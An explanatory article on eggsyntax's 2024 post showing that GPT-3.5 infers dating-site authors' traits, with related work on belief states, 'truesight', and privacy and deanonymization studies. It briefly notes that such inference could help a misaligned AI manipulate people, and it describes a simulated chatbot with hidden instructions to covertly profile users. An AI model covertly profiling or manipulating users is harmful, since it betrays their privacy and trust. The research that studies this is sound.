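# "Language Models Model Us" (eggsyntax, 2024) and what language models infer about the authors of text

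## Why predicting text involves modelling its author

*Language Models Model Us* is a research post that eggsyntax published on the forum LessWrong in May 2024. It came out of the winter 2023–24 session of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newer AI safety researchers with mentors. eggsyntax's mentor was Jessica Rumbelow. The post's central claim is that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, could infer the gender, education and ethnicity of dating-site users from about 300 words of their writing. eggsyntax suspected that such models infer much more, and argued that this ability threatens privacy and would help a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, to deceive or manipulate people.

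Trait inference means guessing an author's characteristics from a text. Deanonymization means working out which named person wrote an anonymous or pseudonymous text. eggsyntax tested trait inference, although most of the observations that led to the experiment were cases of deanonymization.

### Next-token prediction and surprisal

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of existing text, which is called pre-training. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model to give that token a higher probability.

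Surprisal measures a model's prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, a token given a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token given one eighth has 3 bits, and a token given a probability of 1 has 0 bits. Pre-training lowers the model's average surprisal.

A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. If given the first half of a letter, it writes the second half. Companies turn a base model into a chat model by training it further, partly on human ratings of its output, so that it answers as an assistant. In 2024, eggsyntax noted that pre-training still made up the large majority of training, by both computing power and quantity of data.

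*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports that models outperform people at this task by a wide margin, and includes a website where readers can try it themselves. People may therefore misjudge how much a model can infer from a paragraph.

### How knowing the author helps

Suppose that a text comes from one of two types of author, A or B, and that both are equally likely at the outset. The text contains five cues, such as a spelling, a filler word or a habit with commas. Each cue is twice as likely to appear if the author is of type A, and the cues are independent of one another once the type is fixed. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each cue:

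1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

The odds are now 32 to 1 in favour of A, which is a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. A single cue would have given only 67%.

This matters for prediction because the two types go on to write different things. For any way of sorting authors into types, the probability of the next token is a weighted average:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(type | text) × P(next token | type, text)

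Suppose a certain word comes next 10% of the time in text by type A authors and 1% of the time in text by type B authors, and the two types are equally common. A predictor that ignores cues about the author gives the word a probability of 5.5%. If the cues make type A about 97% likely, a predictor that uses them gives the word about 9.7%. When the word appears, its surprisal is 3.4 bits for the second predictor, compared with 4.2 for the first. Sometimes the cues mislead and the second predictor does worse, but its surprisal is lower on average, so training pushes the model toward using the cues.

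Real cues overlap, so the 97% overstates how much five cues would reveal. Someone who writes "colour" probably also writes "favourite", so the second spelling adds little evidence. If all five cues always occurred together, the odds would stay at 2 to 1. But 300 words contain far more than five cues, and most real traits have more than a faint effect on some of them.

eggsyntax gives the short version of the argument: people should not be very surprised at trait inference, since pre-training demands enough understanding of often unknown authors to predict their text token by token. *Truesight*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, goes further and calls the identity of the writer the strongest predictor of what comes next. That is probably too strong, because grammar and subject matter settle many tokens whoever is writing. The argument only needs the author to make some difference that the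 preceding words do not already capture.

By the same reasoning, eggsyntax suggests a possible measure of how well a model understands a user, which is the inverse of its average surprisal at what that user has recently written. eggsyntax compares this to married couples who finish each other's sentences. The measure would mix up understanding of the user with the predictability of the text, because a form letter has low surprisal even for a model with no information about its sender. A better measure would be how much the model's surprisal at a passage falls as it reads more of the person's writing, compared with its surprisal at the same passage without that history. eggsyntax lists the speed of this fall among the questions for later work.

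### The simulator framing

The pseudonymous researcher janus gave the best-known general account of such models in "Simulators", an essay published in September 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* dates the essay to just before ChatGPT and contrasts its account with three older categories from AI safety theory. An agent pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions. Janus argued that GPT-type models are none of these, because training rewards them for matching the text, whether or not it is true and whatever goals it expresses. When a program repeatedly samples a token from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, the output imitates whatever process would have produced that kind of text, which is often a person.

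Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its output, the "simulacra", to objects that move according to those laws. We attribute a failed exam to the student rather than to the laws of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer may come from the character that the prompt evoked, and a different prompt may get a right answer from the same model.

The comparison with physics is imperfect because a physical simulation normally starts from a stated initial condition, while a prompt, as janus acknowledged, leaves most of the situation behind the text unstated. The writer's identity is usually among the missing facts. To continue the text well, the model must infer what it can about the writer and the situation from the cues it has.

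eggsyntax does not use the word "simulator" in the body of the post, and the tie between the two pieces is looser than a shared theory. The post opens with one of janus's demonstrations and cites janus again under related work. Its argument from the pre-training objective is also close to janus's. The word itself appears in the comments, where a reader recommended experiments on base models because a chat persona may be unwilling to speculate, or "decoupled from the true beliefs of the underlying simulator".

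That makes chat models harder to test. If the assistant declines to guess an author's age, the reason may be its training in politeness rather than a lack of information. *Truesight* recommends forcing a choice between fixed options, or reading the options' probabilities directly. eggsyntax also conjectures that chat training probably creates a special role for the current user, so a model may draw different inferences from a user's message than from the same words in a document. eggsyntax sets this possibility aside in the experiment and treats users as ordinary authors.

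### Belief states in small processes

A good predictor's output must match the weighted average above, but this does not establish whether anything inside the network corresponds to the probabilities of the author types. On that question, eggsyntax cites *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, in which Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on text from artificial sources with a known structure.

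Their sources are hidden Markov models. Such a model has a few internal states and emits a token each time it moves from one state to another. The reader sees the tokens but not the states. One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. A reader who joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of one third for each position in the cycle. Suppose the first digit is a 1. It was either the fixed 1, in which case a random digit comes next, or a random digit that happened to be 1, in which case a 0 comes next. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the probabilities are two thirds and one third. If a second 1 follows, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random digit, so the reader now knows that the next digit is 0.

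Shai and colleagues call such a set of probabilities over the hidden states a belief state. Let η be the row vector of current probabilities, and let T(x) be the matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting token x while moving from one given state to another. After token x, the new belief state is ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries. Synchronization is the process by which a reader narrows down the source's hidden state.

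For a source with three states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one of the sources Shai and colleagues used, the points form an intricate fractal. They trained a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, on this source's output. They then fitted a linear map to the triangle from the network's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, even on data kept out of the fit, and the shape emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of belief states and inputs, the points collapsed to the centre, so the fit had not simply imposed the shape.

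A second source emits two random bits and then a third bit that those two determine. Many distinct belief states about this source give the same prediction for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later ones. The network still represented these states differently, although the researchers could see the pattern only when they combined all the layers. Distances between its internal representations closely tracked distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and tracked distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). This result is the more suggestive one for trait inference, because an author's education may affect the next page considerably without affecting the next word.

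Shai and colleagues suggest, as future work, treating each user as a separate component of one large source, with no transitions between components. A model would then have to work out both which user it has and what state that user is in. Their experiments used sources with three to five states and two or three tokens, and did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updating. They point out that for natural language the belief states would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold them only in compressed form, and that nobody could compute the correct belief states for comparison. Extending their results from these small sources to human authors is a conjecture.

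In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-source language models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps from the language models' activations recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, and intervening on that part of the activations changed the predictions as expected. The language models had no special training, but the input was still artificial, and the predictions took about 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle.

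In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one model write ordinary, readable text while a hidden variable with eight states nudged its activations, then trained a small transformer on that text. A linear map from the transformer's activations recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.49 and picked the right state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the full set-up. The experimenter had again chosen the hidden variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as an open question whether similar results hold for abstract variables that occur naturally in language, such as the mode of discourse. A search of a pretrained model's activations found one candidate that passed both a predictive and a causal test. None of these studies used a human author as the hidden source.

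### Truesight and the gwern test

Janus and others informally use "truesight" to mean a model's ability to infer who or what produced its prompt, sometimes including the author's name. The researcher Jozdien recounted two cases in "The Case for More Ambitious Language Model Evals". When Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, tried the GPT-4 base model as a writing assistant, the character it simulated kept insisting that the text was by Drexler. A Haskell programmer gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to the programmer's repository of drafts, with the right name in it. Janus did not know whether any records of these incidents survived.

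Anecdotes of this kind tend to emphasise a model's correct guesses. A commenter on eggsyntax's post described a base model that continued a personal text with a list of "ideas i endorse". The list included several rare opinions that the commenter held but, as far as they could tell, had not hinted at. It also included opinions the commenter did not hold, and the model's continuations missed the commenter's main preoccupation entirely.

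In the comments on Jozdien's post, janus described a more exact test of whether the base model could identify an author. Janus took a comment by gwern, a prolific pseudonymous essayist on AI and other subjects, added the words "comment by", and checked the model's probabilities for the next token. Tokens that begin gwern's name had a combined probability of about 92%. When janus did the same with a comment by Beth Barnes, an AI evaluations researcher, the probability for Barnes's name was about 6%.

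The lower figure, Barnes's, is in one respect more impressive, because Barnes's text moved the odds much further from a much lower start. Barnes's name was about 1,098 times more likely after Barnes's own comment than after gwern's, where its probability must have been around 0.005%. Gwern's name was only about 35 times more likely after gwern's own comment than after Barnes's, because the model already gave gwern some probability of having written Barnes's comment.

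Janus also ran davinci-002, a weaker base model whose training data end at the same date. Its probability for the right name was about 66 times lower for gwern and 576 times lower for Barnes, but it still gave each name roughly four times more probability after that person's own comment than after the other's. Janus took the difference between the models as a sign that truesight improves steeply with scale. Two comments are weak evidence for a trend, though the shared end date rules out newer training data as the explanation.

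Another commenter immediately objected to the choice of gwern, who had written more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. A model trained on so much of one person's prose may recognize it even if it has no general ability to infer things about unfamiliar authors. The subject matter helped too. Janus's prompt did not mention LessWrong, but janus conceded that the content revealed the forum, and that few people write publicly about language models in such detail. *Truesight* lists memorized authors and revealing names or topics among the confounds that a proper test would have to remove, and judges most of the evidence for truesight to be anecdotal. Newer models recognize more writers. In April 2026, The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* described Claude Opus 4.7 naming the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished drafts, though she too has published a lot.

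eggsyntax accepted the point about gwern from the start. Most people have not left a large body of text for a model to learn from, and the post therefore asks what a model can infer about them: people whose names it could not supply, and whose writing, ideally, it has never encountered.

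## The experiment on dating profiles

To measure trait inference, eggsyntax needed writing by people whose traits were on record, and found very few public datasets that had both. The best came from the dating site OkCupid, which in 2012 encouraged its users to answer a series of essay questions. Kim and Escobedo-Land released the profiles for teaching, with the site's permission, in *OkCupid Data for Introductory Statistics and Data Science Courses* (2015). The dataset covers 59,946 people who lived within 25 miles of San Francisco, and pairs their answers to ten essay questions with the sex, age, ethnicity and other details they entered.

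eggsyntax tested gender, sexual orientation, college education, ethnicity and age because datasets recorded them, and would have preferred to study personality, beliefs and credulity, which are harder to measure.

### Preparing the profiles

eggsyntax dropped profiles with less than 400 characters of essay text, about 1% of the total, and profiles with non-standard answers. Most of the non-standard answers concerned ethnicity, for which Kim and Escobedo-Land counted 218 different responses. Leaving out people who listed several ethnicities probably made that question easier.

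eggsyntax also dropped profiles containing words that gave away the author's gender, then shuffled the rest. Most runs used the first 300 profiles, and some used up to 1,200 as a check on statistical noise. The model saw about 300 words per author on average, without the essay questions. The dataset's text was already in lower case, so the model could not use capitalization as a cue.

Many weaker cues remain after this kind of filtering. Kim and Escobedo-Land found the word "wine" in 20.1% of women's profiles and 11.7% of men's. Seeing it therefore multiplies the odds of a female author by about 1.7, close to the factor of two in the earlier worked example. *Tell Me Something I Don’t Know* (Shishido, Narasimhan and Haller, 2016) found that "yoga", "dancing" and "family" were among the nouns most distinctive of women's self-summaries in the same collection, and "computer", "engineer" and "guitar"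 among those most distinctive of men's.

### The question and the forecast

eggsyntax gave GPT-3.5-turbo the essay text followed by a plain question: "Is the author of the preceding text male or female?" The question changed slightly for each trait. For sexual orientation the choices were straight, bisexual and gay, and for age they were 30 or under and over 30. A standing instruction told the model to answer with one word from the choices, and a few examples showed it the format. eggsyntax made no attempt to optimize any of this wording, so a better prompt might have produced better guesses.

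The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among the likely tokens, was 0, so the model chose the most probable one. OpenAI's interface also returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which nearly always included the permitted answers, and eggsyntax treated these probabilities as a forecast. A forecast of 90% "male" and 10% "female" differs from one of 55% and 45%, although the model answers "male" in both cases. In the notes to the code, *py-user-knowledge* (2024), eggsyntax warns that the probabilities vary somewhat between runs even at temperature 0.

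### The Brier score

The main measure in *Language Models Model Us* is the multiclass Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

N is the number of authors and pᵢₖ is the probability the model gave to answer k for author i. The value of yᵢₖ is 1 if that answer is true and 0 if it is not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always puts 100% on a wrong answer scores 2. For a single author and a question with two possible answers:

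- 90% on the right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- An even split scores (0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.50.
- 90% on the wrong answer scores (0.1 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)² = 1.62.

In a footnote, eggsyntax gives 1.0 as the score for an even split between all the classes. The correct score for k classes is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.50 for two classes and 0.67 for three, and approaches 1 as the number of classes grows. The error does not affect the results, but a reader who relied on it would think a score of 0.53 on a two-way question was good, when it is slightly worse than an even split.

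Machine learning researchers more often use cross-entropy, which here would be the model's average surprisal at the true answer. eggsyntax avoided it because the average becomes infinite if the model gives even one true answer a probability of zero, and GPT-3.5 sometimes put all its probability on a wrong answer.

### Results

The baseline forecast uses the same general-population probabilities for every author, regardless of the text. The calibrated columns show GPT-3.5's forecasts after a statistical correction.

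| Trait | Baseline accuracy | Baseline Brier | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 Brier | Calibrated accuracy | Calibrated Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.27 | 85% | 0.17 |
| Sexuality | 93.0% | 0.29 | 67% | 0.42 | 70% | 0.18 |
| Education | 55.6% | 0.58 | 79% | 0.27 | 80% | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 0.44 | 82% | 0.27 | 82% | 0.28 |
| Age | 53.2% | 0.50 | 66% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.31 |
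| Average | 62.5% | 0.46 | 76% | 0.35 | 77% | 0.24 |

GPT-3.5 did well on gender, education and ethnicity. From about 300 words of prose per profile, it predicted gender with 86% accuracy overall. It was very confident about most profiles, and more accurate on those. Kim and Escobedo-Land got a similar result, about 83%, by predicting sex from the users' stated height alone.

With 300 profiles, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way for an accuracy of 86%, and about 5 points for 66%. With 1,200 profiles, these margins halve. Chance cannot plausibly explain the large gains over the baseline, but the results in the table are too imprecise for fine comparisons, such as whether GPT-3.5 infers gender better than ethnicity.

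### Sexuality and age

On sexuality, GPT-3.5 was right 67% of the time, far less often than if it had always answered "straight". It answered "gay" or "bisexual" too readily. It was wrong about 33% of the authors, which is more than the gay and bisexual share of the dataset, so it must have mislabelled many straight authors. When most authors are straight, a forecaster needs strong evidence before giving another answer, and GPT-3.5 seems to have acted on weak evidence.

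GPT-3.5 failed on age for a different reason, because it was much too sure of its answers. It could tell older from younger authors to some extent, with an accuracy of 66% against a baseline of 53.2%, a difference well outside the margin of error. eggsyntax groups age with sexuality as a trait on which the model guesses no better than the baseline, but this is true only of the Brier score. A forecaster that always put 86% on its preferred answer and was right 66% of the time would score 0.53, the same as GPT-3.5. If it had put 66% on that answer each time, it would have scored 0.45 and beaten the baseline.

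Some newer models are still overconfident about age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its author. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 made 23% of the matches correctly, when random guessing would average 33%, and reported an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 made 94% correctly and reported an average confidence of only 67%. When Lee removed the list of candidates and asked for an age, even Claude Fable 5 guessed the 17-year-old's age to within about three years in only 26% of trials. Lee chose these texts because they run against stereotype, so the results do not show how often models misjudge age in ordinary writing.

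### What calibration changes

A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the forecasts come true. *Probability calibration*, part of the manual for the machine learning library scikit-learn, gives the example that about 80% of the cases given a probability near 0.8 should be positive. Calibration can also mean adjusting forecasts to make them better calibrated.

eggsyntax used isotonic regression, which takes forecasts with known outcomes and fits a curve from the stated probability to the observed frequency. The curve may stay level or rise but never fall. Suppose that GPT-3.5 gives a group of authors a 90% chance of being over 30, and that 70% of them are. The curve then turns 90% into 70%. It does not swap the order of any two authors, so on a two-way question the preferred answer changes only if the correction carries a forecast across the 50% line.

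This explains why calibration improved the Brier scores for gender, sexuality and age so much but barely changed accuracy. It corrected the model's confidence without adding information about the authors. eggsyntax left it out of the main results because the post is mostly about what a model can infer by itself. Someone using a model to invade people's privacy could apply the correction if they had enough examples with known answers.

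The calibrated scores may look better than they should. Scikit-learn's documentation advises against isotonic calibration with far fewer than 1,000 samples because it tends to overfit, and most of eggsyntax's runs used 300. The post also doesn't state whether eggsyntax used different profiles to fit the curve and to score it. If the profiles were the same, part of the improvement is an artefact.

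### Problems in the table

The baseline is weaker than it looks, because dating-site users in San Francisco differ from the general population. On education it scores 0.58, which is worse than an even split. Suppose that the baseline gave every author a 35% chance of having a college education, while 55.6% of the sample had one. Its score would be:

2 × (0.556 × 0.65² + 0.444 × 0.35²) = 0.58

A fairer comparison would use the shares in the sample itself, for a score of 0.49. GPT-3.5's 0.27 is still far better.

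Two of the baseline accuracies do not fit the dataset. Kim and Escobedo-Land found that 60% of the users were men and 86% were straight, so always giving the most common answer should have been right about 60% and 86% of the time, not 50.4% and 93%. Pruning may have changed these shares, but the baseline's Brier score suggests that pruning does not explain the 93% for sexuality. eggsyntax took the baseline forecast from Gallup: 92.4% straight, 3.7% gay and 4.3% bisexual. This forecast scores about 0.01 for a straight author and 1.78 for a gay or bisexual one, so an average of 0.29 is possible only if about 16% of the sample was gay or bisexual. Always answering "straight" would then have been right about 84% of the time. GPT-3.5's 67% is still below that baseline, but by about 17 points rather than 26.

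The calibrated result for sexuality is harder to accept. A calibrated forecaster should be right at least as often as someone who always gives the most common answer, because it chooses a different answer only when that answer is more likely. The table shows 70% accuracy, well below what always giving the most common answer would achieve, whether that is 84% or 93%.

The 70% also conflicts with the Brier score beside it. If a forecaster is calibrated, its expected score for one author is 1 − Σpₖ². This cannot be lower than 1 minus its highest probability, and the average of its highest probabilities is its accuracy. Therefore:

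Brier score ≥ 1 − accuracy

For sexuality, an accuracy of 70% requires a score of at least 0.30, but the table shows 0.18. The score for age, 0.31 at 67%, is also below its limit of 0.33, but the gap is small enough to be sampling error. eggsyntax does not explain the figures for sexuality. A programming error is plausible, since the notes to the code describe it as "HORRIBLE CODE" and mention that GPT-4 wrote most of the individual functions. It would be best to disregard the calibrated row for sexuality. The main findings on gender, education and ethnicity do not depend on it, because they come from the uncalibrated forecasts.

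### Giveaway words and memorized profiles

The result for gender might partly reflect authors stating their gender outright. However, removing the profiles with giveaway words lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%, a change within the margin of error. The table's figure is 86%, which gives an idea of how much the runs varied. eggsyntax kept this filter but did not build similar ones for the other traits, so accuracy on those may owe more to some authors plainly mentioning their degree, their age or their partner's sex.

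The other possibility is that GPT-3.5 had memorized the profiles, which had been public for years in a file that lists each person's traits beside their essays. eggsyntax therefore repeated the gender test on Persuade 2.0, which was too recent to have been in the training data. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* describes it as more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, with demographic information about each writer. Accuracy was 80% on these essays, down from 90% on the dating profiles.

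The ten-point drop is probably too large to be chance. But the students wrote on set topics such as mobile phones in school, and eggsyntax points out that gender may be harder to infer from such essays, which could explain the whole drop. The check therefore cannot show whether memorization also contributed. It does show that GPT-3.5 could infer gender from essays that it had not memorized and that were not about their authors. There is no such check for education or ethnicity.

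### The missing gain from GPT-4

eggsyntax also briefly compared the oldest available version of GPT-3.5 with the newest GPT-4, from April 2024, and found no clear difference in accuracy. This was unexpected, since a stronger predictor should infer more about authors, and Staab and colleagues had found in 2023 that larger models did.

A commenter suggested that companies train chat models to avoid demographic bias, which would make tests of this kind underestimate what the models can infer. Rumbelow, eggsyntax's mentor, had proposed the same explanation for the missing gain. A base model would be the natural comparison, but OpenAI had recently restricted access to token probabilities, and eggsyntax was not sure how to get the right ones. A commenter recommended the base version of Llama 3 70B, an open model. Noise is another possible explanation for the missing gain, because a brief comparison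 on a few hundred profiles could easily miss an improvement of a few points.

A later study shows how much a chat model's reluctance to guess can affect its results. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o about the students who wrote more than 5,000 Persuade 2.0 essays and allowed it to answer "uncertain". It named a gender for only 8% of the essays, and about 92% of those answers were right. GPT-3.5, which had to choose, was right on 80% of its essays. GPT-4o may therefore have had some evidence of gender in the essays where it named none, although the results don't prove that training had suppressed an ability to infer it.

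GPT-4o was much less cautious about whether the students were native speakers of English. It answered for 99% of the essays and was correct about 82% of the time. In five of the six sets of essays, always answering "native" would have been more accurate. GPT-3.5 failed similarly on sexuality, where one answer was also far more common than the rest.

### Objections and the author's later view

In the comments on *Language Models Model Us*, a reader objected that people write dating profiles to describe themselves, which makes it easier to infer things about them from profiles than from tweets or professional writing. eggsyntax agreed that the profiles were "easy mode" but cited the 80% result on student essays as evidence that the advantage was limited.

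gwern offered several explanations for the poor result on age. The users of a dating site are mostly young, so the model may have been expecting the much wider spread of ages found in other text. A dividing line at 30 makes this worse: it cuts through the middle of the group, and a 29-year-old writes much like a 32-year-old. Some users may also have lied about their age to stay under 30. More generally, all the labels are self-reported, and gwern suggested treating the results as a loose lower bound on what the model can infer. eggsyntax accepted this, and added that the unoptimized prompts were another reason to do so. For gender and ethnicity the argument is reasonable, since random errors in the labels make a good guesser look worse. It is less safe for traits that authors may have stated in their essays, because the filter for giveaway words covered only gender.

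eggsyntax later reviewed the post and stood by its claims, while calling the project somewhat redundant with an existing paper. The review recommends a straightforward replication on newer models, which eggsyntax expects to do much better than GPT-3.5. The official dataset no longer allows one. In 2021, Kim and Escobedo-Land shuffled the essays so that they no longer line up with the profiles, and added random noise to the ages. Anyone repeating the experiment would need an older copy or a different collection of texts.

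## Larger studies and the risk to privacy

eggsyntax's privacy argument begins with a preference: people may not want the models they use to infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs as a matter of routine. The harm can come from the model itself or from someone who uses it to profile other people. In the comments, eggsyntax expected most of the near-term risk to come from governments and companies, with some blackmail as well.

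Some inferences are useful, since a model should explain gravity differently to an eight-year-old and to a physics postgraduate. But there is no good reason for an airline's chatbot to infer a passenger's secrets, and eggsyntax saw this as a reason to use narrower systems where they are enough.

Dating profiles were an easy case, as eggsyntax acknowledged. Other researchers have used Reddit comments, ChatGPT histories and transcribed speech.

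### Reddit comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had already run a larger experiment in *Beyond Memorization*, which eggsyntax discovered only after starting work. They gave nine language models 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to guess each author's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Larger models did better. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

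Many of the cues were facts rather than habits of style. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 names the city. Clues like this survive ordinary anonymization. After the researchers used a commercial tool to remove places, names, dates and numbers, GPT-4 still guessed the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

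GPT-4's 85.5% measures agreement with labels that the researchers assigned themselves after reading the profiles, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They kept only the labels they were at least "quite certain" about. These made up about a quarter of the total, or 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The score therefore covers only traits that a careful human reader could work out. If the reader and the model shared a stereotype, both could be wrong and the study would count the guess as correct. The dating-site users reported their own traits, and they included people whose writing gave no clue, so GPT-3.5's 86% on their gender is not comparable with GPT-4's 97.8% on sex.

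This objection applies less to the study's evidence on cost and time. Staab and colleagues estimate that using the models cost about a hundredth as much as using human labellers and took a 240th of the time.

They also simulated a chatbot that profiles its own users. GPT-4 played the chatbot, which was friendly but had hidden instructions to find out where users lived and their age and sex. It also played the users, who were instructed not to reveal these things. The chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. No real people took part, so the result shows only that such a chatbot is easy to build.

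### Donated ChatGPT histories

The main analysis in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) covers the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers had each person's age, gender and country from a survey and from the records of the crowdworking site that recruited the participants, so they did not have to guess these labels.

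An automated count found personal information in 34.5% of the donors' 1.24 million messages. This figure is probably too high, because the instructions for the count treated whatever users asked about as their own situation unless they clearly indicated otherwise. For the main test, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to remove messages in which users described themselves outright, for example as a single mother. The model then tried to infer each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

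Zaman and Garimella report the results as F1 scores. For a given group, precision is the share of people given that label who really belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group who received the label. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For women, precision was 0.76 and recall 0.50, for an F1 of about 0.6. For men, precision was 0.79 and recall 0.89, for an F1 of 0.84. The weighted F1, which averages the two scores in proportion to the 360 women and 697 men, was 0.76. The model was right about 76% of the time, while always answering "male" would have been right 66% of the time.

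| Trait | Always the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model could infer country partly from language, since a Brazilian who writes in Portuguese gives a strong clue in the first message. Place names may also have helped, because it is unclear whether they were removed from the text. The paper's introduction describes a separate tool that removed names and places, but the methods section mentions using it only to count disclosures. The model barely beat the conventional classifier on age.

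Most of the evidence for country and gender appeared early in the histories. The researchers gave the model longer and longer portions of each history and noted the portion at which its answer became correct and stayed correct. The median for both country and gender was 5%, the smallest portion they tried, while the median for age was 70%. The histories averaged roughly a thousand messages, so 5% is about 50 messages.

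These medians exclude people for whom the model never settled on the correct answer. They also obscure a difference between the sexes, with medians of 5% for men and 20% for women. A model that assumes "male" until it sees contrary evidence will be right about men immediately, without having learned anything about them.

### Exposure and misattribution

The errors suggest that the model made this assumption. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and got only about half of them right. It did not identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It also gave the wrong country for about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians, often placing them in the United States or Britain.

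Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's written explanations and found four recurring assumptions. The model associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. Three of these assumptions could be wrong about a Nigerian woman who works in software and writes fluent English. A model's stated reasons don't always reflect how it produced its answer, but here the model's errors are consistent with these assumptions.

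This harms people in two ways. Those who fit the patterns the model has learned lose privacy, because it infers their traits correctly even after someone has removed what they wrote about themselves. The model gives everyone else a false profile. An advertising system that relied on that profile might show them different jobs, loans or housing, and they would have no easy way to find out why. Zaman and Garimella did not measure such consequences, but their results do show that average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk, because the same model can reveal one user's traits and get another's wrong.

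Search histories also reveal personal traits. A group of 212 Indian users donated their Google and YouTube histories as well as their ChatGPT histories. The model inferred age, education and voting preference best from ChatGPT histories, but inferred gender, religion and income better from search histories.

The main results come from one open model and from crowdworkers who were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries' populations. In a check on 100 guesses per trait, Llama 3.3 70B was 13 to 15 percentage points more accurate than a related model with 8 billion parameters. This agrees with the trend Staab and colleagues found, so stronger models may well infer more.

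### Speech and age

Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested whether traits remain detectable in automatic transcripts of speech. They used podcasts with more than 12,500 speakers and asked models whether two transcripts came from people of the same sex, accent group or age group. Their main measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Random guessing gives 0.5.

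When the two transcripts came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 0.27 for accent (North American or other), 0.38 for sex and 0.46 for age. The words alone therefore carry some information about accent and sex, but the models found little about age. Inaccurate labels may partly explain the poor result for age. Software assigned the labels from the recordings, and in a small check, human listeners agreed with it on sex 98% of the time but on age only 64%.

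Age was also a weak point in the dating profiles and the ChatGPT histories. The three exam answers that Lee collected suggest one reason. The least accurate models most often attributed the 17-year-old's formal, hedged answer to the 28-year-old, apparently treating formality as a sign of maturity. Llama made the opposite mistake with older ChatGPT users, underestimating their ages because of their interests. One model's accuracy rose by 21 points when Lee added to the prompt that writers adapt their style to their audience.

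### From traits to names

Each trait correctly inferred about an author narrows the search for their identity. Age and country alone do not identify someone, but a combination of a few traits can. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

Lermen and colleagues tested deanonymization on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed direct identifiers and asked an AI agent with web access to work out who each user was. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, and when it named someone it was right 90% of the time.

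Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to stay anonymous, and may mention their careers freely. Difficulty also varied widely between their tests. With a different method, tuned so that 99% of its matches were right, they linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, but matched only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film communities.

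They argue that most pseudonymous people have been safe because nobody would spend hours unmasking them, and that an agent can do the work in minutes. They do not argue that AI sees clues a skilled investigator would miss.

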